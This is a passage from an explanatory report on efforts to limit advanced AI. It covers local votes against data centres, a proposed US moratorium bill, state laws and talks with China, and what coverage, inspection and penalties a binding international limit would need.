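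The estimate could be too low if these votes lead many more towns to refuse data centres. At the middle guess, each measure removed about 0.04 gigawatts, so it would take nearly 600 such measures to remove half of AI's expected growth. But a project can move only while other places will accept it. As more towns refused, moving would become slower and more expensive, and fewer measures would be needed. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

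A national moratorium would stop data-centre construction across the country, which hundreds of local votes could not do. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026. Their bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his Senate office, Sanders presents the limit on data centres as a way to slow advances in AI capability for the safety of humanity.

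Many of the towns had a narrower aim. A developer that paid for its own power plant, used little water and gave the town a generous share of its taxes might win some of these votes next time, however capable its models were. A developer could also build abroad, which would completely satisfy an American town but make a later American limit harder to enforce.

### What a binding limit would need

To prevent advanced AI rather than inconvenience some of its builders, a limit has to cover every capable developer, let others check that they comply, and make cheating costly. The measures so far meet these conditions to very different degrees:

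| Measure | What it restricts | Who it covers | How others could detect a violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill (not law) | Capability | Developers in the United States | A federal department monitors development | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution of companies |
| State laws | Neither use nor capability | Large frontier developers | Companies' reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
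| What Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks | Military use | The United States and China | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| Local data-centre votes | Physical capacity | Builders in about 40 places | Neighbours can see the site | Varies from place to place |

Coverage is the hardest condition for a single country to meet. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct American officials to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it could not stop a laboratory in China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without such an agreement. Congress could answer them by having the law's strictest limits take effect only once China adopted matching ones. That would suit a country that wants to hold back only if its rival does, as in Grace's mixed game.

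Inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds. If they had a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a training run that took six months, the run would escape notice about 26 percent of the time (0.8^6). With a 40 percent chance each month, it would escape about 5 percent of the time. Inspectors have an advantage while the most capable models need data centres the size of Colossus 2, which is hard to hide. But if algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, the work of a 946-megawatt data centre will need only about 26 megawatts after two years, even without better chips. Unless the limit came into force soon, inspectors would have to track the chips themselves.

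Nobody knows how soon governments would need to act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It points out that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress and make forecasts even less reliable. Governments that waited until superintelligence was clearly close might have no time left to negotiate inspections.

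Finally, penalties have to deter whoever decides to break the limits. The threat of 20 years in prison could stop an American executive, and perhaps the researchers too. It would not deter a government that orders its own laboratory to break a treaty. Other countries would have to threaten that government, for example with the loss of its supply of advanced chips, and be willing to carry out the threat even if doing so hurt them too.
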